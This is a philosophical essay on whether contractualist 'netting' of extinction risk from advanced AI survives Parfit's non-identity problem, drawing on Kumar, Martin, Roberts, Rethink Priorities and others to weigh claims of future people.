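Mogensen's doubt about people who may never exist is also a problem for netting, which compares a person's prospect if someone builds advanced AI with that person's prospect if nobody does. Most people born later this century would exist in only one of these cases, so they would have no second prospect to compare.

Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had waited a few months, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, present decisions therefore affect whether future people exist, how many there are and who they are. A few generations after a major policy, everyone alive may be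 someone who would not have existed without it. Advanced AI would presumably have this effect.

Suppose developers could launch advanced AI in 2040, with a 1% chance that it kills everyone at once. If the launch goes well, Ana's parents will conceive her in 2080. If nobody ever builds AI, her parents will never meet, and another couple will conceive Ben instead.

| | AI succeeds | AI kills everyone | Nobody builds AI |
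|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lives, with a 2% risk of dying in a catastrophe | Never exists | Never exists |
| Ben | Never exists | Never exists | Lives, with a 4% risk of dying in a catastrophe |

A developer could truthfully say that AI would halve the risk for people born in 2080, even though it would lower no individual's risk. The group's risk would fall because different people would be born, just as a basketball team's average height can rise when it replaces its players.

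Premise 4 of the argument for netting requires the same people to bear the added risk and the background risk. But Ana never faces the dangers of a world without AI, Ben never faces the dangers of a world with it, and a failed launch in 2040 can't kill either of them. Premise 5 requires each person's total risk to fall, but Ana has no risk in a world without AI to compare with her 2%. If we counted never existing as perfect safety, AI would raise Ana's risk from zero, and she would have a complaint about the only world in which she lives. If we counted it as death, we would have to count every child that anyone might have conceived as a death too.

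So the developer can't claim to have made Ana safer, and Ana can't complain that AI endangered her. Ben might have preferred a world without AI, but he will never exist if someone builds it, so he can't complain either.

Two of the writers discussed earlier avoid this problem. Curran, who argues that claims to protection from remote catastrophes are weak, sets aside both non-identity and changes in population size, and assumes that future people can complain just as existing people can. Bostrom counts only people now alive. If we follow Bostrom, netting still works for living people, but a developer can't cite benefits that arrive after those people die, and her critics can't object on behalf of the generations that extinction would prevent.

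### Does extinction wrong the people it prevents?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks critics have no basis for that objection. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she argues that we wrong someone by failing to take her interests into account. A principle that lets us not create a person can't burden the person we don't create, because she never exists. Existence is not one of a person's interests either, since she must exist before she can have any. Finneron-Burns adds that if possible people could object to not being created, nearly everything we do might be wrong.

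In her view, extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who already exist, such as killing them early. A failed launch in 2040 would wrong billions of people, but neither Ana nor Ben would be among them.

Jonathan Glover's example of an infertility pill shows what is hard to accept about this. If everyone takes the pill, each living person's well-being rises from 8 to 10, in the illustrative numbers of *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025), but nobody can have children and humanity dies out. If everyone alive prefers this, it is hard to see who could object. Jeff McMahan thinks taking the pill would still make things worse, and that the explanation must refer to the people who would otherwise have had good lives.

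In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) try to give people not yet born a place in contractualism. They start from the idea in Parfit's last paper that existence can be *good for* someone without being *better for* her than never existing. "Better for" requires comparing two outcomes for the same person, which is impossible if she exists in only one, whereas "good for" requires only the outcome in which she lives. So by not bringing someone into existence, we can fail to do something that would have been good for her, even though we don't leave her worse off.

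They also point out that we would surely wrong a child by creating her if we knew that her life would be miserable. The kind of life she would have is what matters to her, not existence itself. If a terrible life can give us a reason not to create someone, they see no reason to rule out from the start that a good life can give us a reason to create someone.

Some philosophers go further and treat never existing as equivalent to a life of zero value. Every possible person we don't create would then have the same complaint as someone forced to live such a life, so hardly any act would be permissible. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this by treating claims to existence as a different kind of claim, which can count for less than an existing person's claim to be better off.

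This reply allows a different form of netting. If we don't build AI, Ana has a claim against us for denying her the chance to exist, and if we do, Ben does. If their lives would be equally good, the stronger claim belongs to whoever is more likely to be born under the option that makes their birth possible. That depends on how likely humanity is to survive until 2080 with and without AI, which is the same comparison of total extinction risks that netting makes for a living person. But the developer can no longer say that each person exchanges a larger danger for a smaller one, because building AI makes Ana's birth possible and rules out Ben's.

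The cost of the reply becomes clear if the two lives are not equally good. Suppose AI would make possible the 1,400-year lives of Bostrom's basic model, but only for people treated before birth, so that nobody now alive would gain anything. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, and we ignore other dangers:

- Ana's claim to be created is 1,400 · (1 − *x*) years.
- Ben's claim is 80 years.
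- The 35-year-old woman from the earlier example, who has 55 years left, has a complaint of 55*x* years against the launch.

If we weigh all these years equally, Ana's claim is strongest at any risk below about 94%. Even if claims to existence counted for only a hundredth as much as other claims, hers would outweigh the woman's complaint at any risk below about 20%. A contractualist could avoid this result by giving living people absolute priority, but then claims to existence would matter little except to break ties.

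Beard and Kaczmarek regard the denial that possible people have claims as one legitimate position among several, and argue only that contractualism doesn't require it. That seems right. But if possible people do have claims, existing people must have very strong priority over them, or a developer could be justified in gambling with the living for the sake of people who need never exist.

### What the living lose when humanity ends

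We can also explain much of what is bad about extinction by looking at people who already exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal life but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but everyone is infertile.

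Scheffler expects that many activities would seem pointless to people who knew there would be no later generations. A researcher might stop looking for a cancer cure that would take a century to find, and even reading or music might matter less. He concludes that we depend more than we realize on strangers being born after we die. If he is right, many people would have a strong reason to refuse Glover's pill, even if it made their lives more comfortable.

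A contractualist can count this interest because it belongs to particular living people. It is also common enough to be one of Scanlon's generic reasons, though people surely differ in how much they care. It gives a person a complaint against extinction from any cause, so it doesn't make extinction by AI worse than extinction by a virus.

The loss of humanity's future matters when we compare extinction with catastrophes that leave survivors. On the superforecasters' numbers, AI reduces a person's overall risk of death if it removes more than about 56% of the risk from nuclear war and pandemics. If she regards the loss of humanity's future as half as bad as her own death, AI has to remove about two thirds of that risk, because extinction makes up a larger share of the danger from AI than of the danger from nuclear war and pandemics.

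On Scheffler's argument, a living person's complaint is no stronger when humanity's lost future contains trillions of people instead of billions, unless she cares about the difference. Frick tries to fill this gap by valuing humanity's survival for its own sake. Beard and Kaczmarek note that this abandons Scanlon's rule that impersonal values can't ground a complaint. So Frick needs a moral principle from outside contractualism here, as he did for the trapped miner.

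### Complaints that belong to a position

None of this lets Ana object if the people who built AI left her in a dangerous world. In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) tries to explain how she could, using Parfit's Risky Policy case. A community buries nuclear waste to live slightly better for the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. Their lives were worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had chosen a safer policy.

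Kumar thinks the community wronged them, and would have wronged future people even without the earthquake, just as a reckless driver wrongs a child he narrowly misses. He argues that the non-identity problem seems to rule this out only because we misunderstand risk. To estimate his own chance of going bald by fifty, for example, he has to choose a group of similar men and find out how many go bald. A risk to a person is always a risk to someone of a certain description, and the description that matters for the nuclear waste is "a person who will live in the further future".

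Contractualist complaints are general in the same way. An employer can work out what she will owe an employee before she has hired anyone. According to Kumar, people get their complaints from the *standpoint* they occupy, meaning a position and the reasons that people in it typically have. Someone in the far future has reason not to want radiation to kill her at 40, whoever she turns out to be. Scanlon has since suggested a similar answer, though he added that he had no worked-out view.

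For Ana and Ben, the relevant standpoint is that of a person born in 2080. That person faces a 4% risk without AI and a 2% risk with it, so netting works again. The same standpoint can also count against AI. If AI protected us but left people born in 2080 with a 6% risk instead of 4%, they would have a complaint that the non-identity problem would otherwise rule out.

If a launch fails, nobody will occupy the standpoint of a person born in 2080. Kumar explicitly excludes an interest in existing from a standpoint, so that person's standpoint includes the safety that follows a successful launch but not the extinction that follows a failed one. Suppose people alive today also face a 4% background risk, which a successful AI would reduce to 2%. If we consider only people alive today, the launch risk must be below about 2%. If we add a person born in 2080, who has a complaint of two percentage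 points against not building AI, the limit rises to about 4%. At a launch risk between those limits, a developer could make everyone now alive less safe for the sake of people who won't exist if the launch fails.

Kumar doesn't discuss AI and might reject this use of his view. But the conclusion seems to follow from counting later people's safety while giving no weight to whether any later people exist. On his account, a risky policy that leaves nobody in the future was wrong, even though it wronged no one.

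### Could Ana have been Ben?

Martin (2024) argues in *Navigating Nonidentity* that appeals to types of people don't fit Scanlon's theory. A type can't have reasons, because reasons belong to persons. If Ana herself objects that people of her type do worse, her complaint is no longer about what happens to her.

Martin's example is a choice between two medical programs for people with a rare, painful disease. Treatment A is more effective, while treatment B is cheaper and leaves money for other health care. Each works only for patients with certain medical characteristics, and nobody could benefit from both. B looks worse if we ask what is best for "a future patient", but that description omits the most important fact about some patients, which is that only B can help them. Such a patient would be very surprised to hear that choosing B had wronged her.

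An ex ante contractualist can reply that we often don't know which patients could use which treatment. If a sick woman might turn out to suit either program, "future patient" describes her prospect well, and A may be the better bet for her. Martin accepts this but argues that it doesn't help with non-identity, because the sick woman already exists and we just don't know which treatment she could use. In the non-identity case, there is no one who might turn out to be either Ana or Ben, however little we know about 2080.

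This seems to be a decisive objection to netting by types, at least if netting means that each person gains. It also fits the earlier reply to Mahtani's puzzles about description, which counts a description if it picks out a definite person before we act. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" meets that test but "a person born in 2080" doesn't, so a contractualist who used that reply to protect the Californian would need a separate reason to let Kumar's future person complain.

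The objection is weaker against Kumar's verdict on the nuclear waste case. He can say that a woman dying of radiation at 40 has a reason to object to dying that way, without comparing her life to another she might have led. We need a comparison only when we ask whether a different principle would have imposed as great a burden on anyone. Martin treats non-comparative complaints like hers as a separate proposal and sets them aside.

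Parfit also worried that people who owe their lives to a risky policy might waive any complaint about it. Kumar answers that someone who can't regret a decision can still blame the people who made it. The community that chose the policy treated the lives of future people as hardly worth protecting, and a woman who owes her life to that choice can resent this attitude even if she is glad to exist.

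### Whoever is there

Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, compares outcomes for whoever fits a description, such as a couple's first child. He distinguishes what is better in this sense, or better *de dicto*, from what is better for a particular person. If the couple wait until an illness has passed before conceiving, their first child may be healthier than the first child they would otherwise have had, although these are two different children.

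In this sense, AI would be better for "the people of 2080", since they would be safer, whoever they are. But as Martin points out, Hare doesn't suppose that an actual child is wronged when someone neglects a duty of this kind. That makes his approach less useful to a contractualist than Kumar's. It may give a developer a reason to care how safe later people are, but it doesn't give anyone a complaint. It also doesn't help with a failed launch, after which nobody fills the role.

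Rethink Priorities rejects the *de dicto* reading for a different reason. Contractualism is supposed to explain why morality moves us, by appealing to our desire to justify ourselves to others. Most people don't care about justifying themselves to whoever lives in the far future, so contractualism would lose that explanation on this reading. This objection is not very strong, because plenty of people wonder what later generations will think of them, and those who don't may be failing to care about something they should.

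### Discounting Ana by the odds against her

Rethink Priorities proposes treating possible people as if they already had claims, and weighting each claim by the probability that the person will exist. It considers this generous because many contractualists think possible people have no claims at all.

The discount is enormous. By the paper's figures, a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his life and a woman has about 350,000 eggs. Even if we know who the parents will be, the chance that a given child will be Ana is therefore roughly one in 700 quadrillion (7 × 10^17). The example stipulated that her parents would conceive her if AI went well, but no real developer could know this about anyone.

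This gives both Ana and Ben a prospect under each option, provided that we also assign a value to never existing. But their claims are too weak to affect the decision, which again depends on the claims of people now alive. Rethink Priorities concedes that, for people now alive, the size of the danger and how much anyone can reduce it are what matter. If extinction from AI is likely enough, and we can reduce the risk enough, preventing it could take priority even over bed nets.

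The method has a serious problem, however. Suppose someone hides a bomb under a school, timed to explode in 150 years. We can be almost sure that it will kill children, but each possible child has only a tiny chance of being there. If a child would lose 70 years of life, dividing that by 700 quadrillion reduces her complaint to about three billionths of a second. Under this method, nobody would have to spend even a minute digging up the bomb.

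That can't be right, because the discount mostly reflects our ignorance about *which* children will be in the school, not doubt that there will be children in it. It is like discounting the laborers' complaints in the minefield, but vastly larger. Kumar's standpoints handle the bomb much better, because a pupil at the school runs a very high risk of dying whoever she is. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, also resists making everything depend on particular identities. We can expect there to be persons in 2080 without expecting any of them to be Ana, and he argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and therefore have at least some rights now.

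### Protection without a right to be created

If Ana can demand protection before she is conceived, it may seem that she can also demand to be conceived. Both claims come from someone who doesn't yet exist, and existence might well be the larger benefit. McMahan's parity argument makes this point. Most people think a child's future misery counts against creating her, so by the same reasoning a child's future happiness should count in favor.

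Roberts thinks the two cases differ because a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists or will exist in it. She calls this the loss distinction thesis. A miserable child's suffering counts against the outcome in which she suffers, because she exists in it. If a happy child is never conceived, her loss doesn't count against that outcome, because she never exists in it. Roberts accepts that possible people matter for their own sake, and even that existence can be better for someone than never existing, but she thinks only some of their losses matter morally.

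Suppose that in 2085 a government could install a safeguard that would cut Ana's risk from 2% to 1%, but doesn't. Ana exists in that outcome, so the extra risk counts against it. If nobody had built AI, she would never have existed, and her missing out on life wouldn't have counted against that outcome. We can therefore consistently protect Ana without owing it to her to create her. A contractualist has a good reason to draw the line there, because only someone who exists can ask for a justification, as Ana can for the government's neglect.

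Roberts's distinction doesn't restore netting. Ana loses nothing if someone builds AI, since otherwise she wouldn't exist, and Ben loses nothing if nobody does. The distinction also gives Ana no complaint about a hasty launch, because waiting nine years for better safety work would probably have changed who met whom, and her parents would never have conceived her. She can complain only about dangers that someone could have reduced without preventing her existence, such as the danger from the missing safeguard.

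Kumar's view gives her more protection, because a person born in 2080 can object to a hasty launch whoever she is. The view leaves the interest in existence out of the standpoint, so no one has a claim to be created. But this also means that a failed launch doesn't count from that standpoint. If we add a claim to existence, the failed launch counts, but then Ana's claim to a very long life may outweigh the lives of people who are already here. The safest course for a contractualist is probably to let later people object to the dangers they would live with, but not to let their safety justify a launch that is a bad bet for the living. The contractualist would need an argument for treating the objection and the justification differently, and Kumar's standpoints don't provide one.

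### Whose caution counts when nobody is born yet?

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by asking what future people would want her attitude to risk to be. Pettigrew's blend of everyone's attitudes, which favors the cautious ones, would include the attitudes of people not yet born.

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) objects that a choice can change which attitudes to risk future people will have. It imagines a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. The earlier child would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. The later child would be a different person who would grow up loving risk but be certain to have a merely satisfied life.

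Let the very happy life be worth 10, the satisfied one 5 and the very unhappy one 0. Suppose the cautious child gives an even chance of happiness a weight of one quarter, and the bold child gives it three quarters. The earlier gamble is then worth 2.5 by the cautious child's standards and 7.5 by the bold child's. If the woman takes the gamble, she has the cautious child, whose attitude implies that she should have waited. If she waits, she has the bold child, whose attitude implies that she should have taken the gamble.

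Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that judging each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would create also leads to an odd result. Suppose a child raised in a quiet suburb would be cautious and one raised in the city would be bold. Each would have an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life, worth 11 or 1 in the suburb and 10 or 0 in the city. Given their attitudes to risk, the suburban gamble is worth 3.5 to the cautious child and the city gamble is worth 7.5 to the bold one. Under this rule, the parents would have to choose the city, even though both a happy life and an unhappy life would be better in the suburb.

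The same could happen with Ana and Ben. If growing up with advanced AI made people bolder, Ana's attitude might favor building it, while Ben's might favor not building it. A developer who asked only Ana would be consulting someone whose outlook and existence depended on the decision she was supposed to inform.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that we should give extra weight to cautious people. Pettigrew imagines a lead hiker who must decide whether to climb on in bad weather without being able to consult the hikers roped to him, some of whom are known to be cautious. He should turn back, and Pettigrew thinks this is because he owes weight to their caution. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it is more natural to say that he should avoid serious risks of harm to which the others haven't consented. That explanation doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, so it would hold even if we knew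 nothing about how future people will think.

Pettigrew even considers whether great caution could support *hastening* human extinction, because the future might be long and miserable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone with this fear could work directly against the causes of such a future, like permanent totalitarianism or war. However cautious one is, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely if both reduce the chance of a miserable future equally. They also doubt that humanity would ever die out voluntarily, since so many people want children. Any attempt to cause extinction would probably require force, and might make a long and miserable future more likely.
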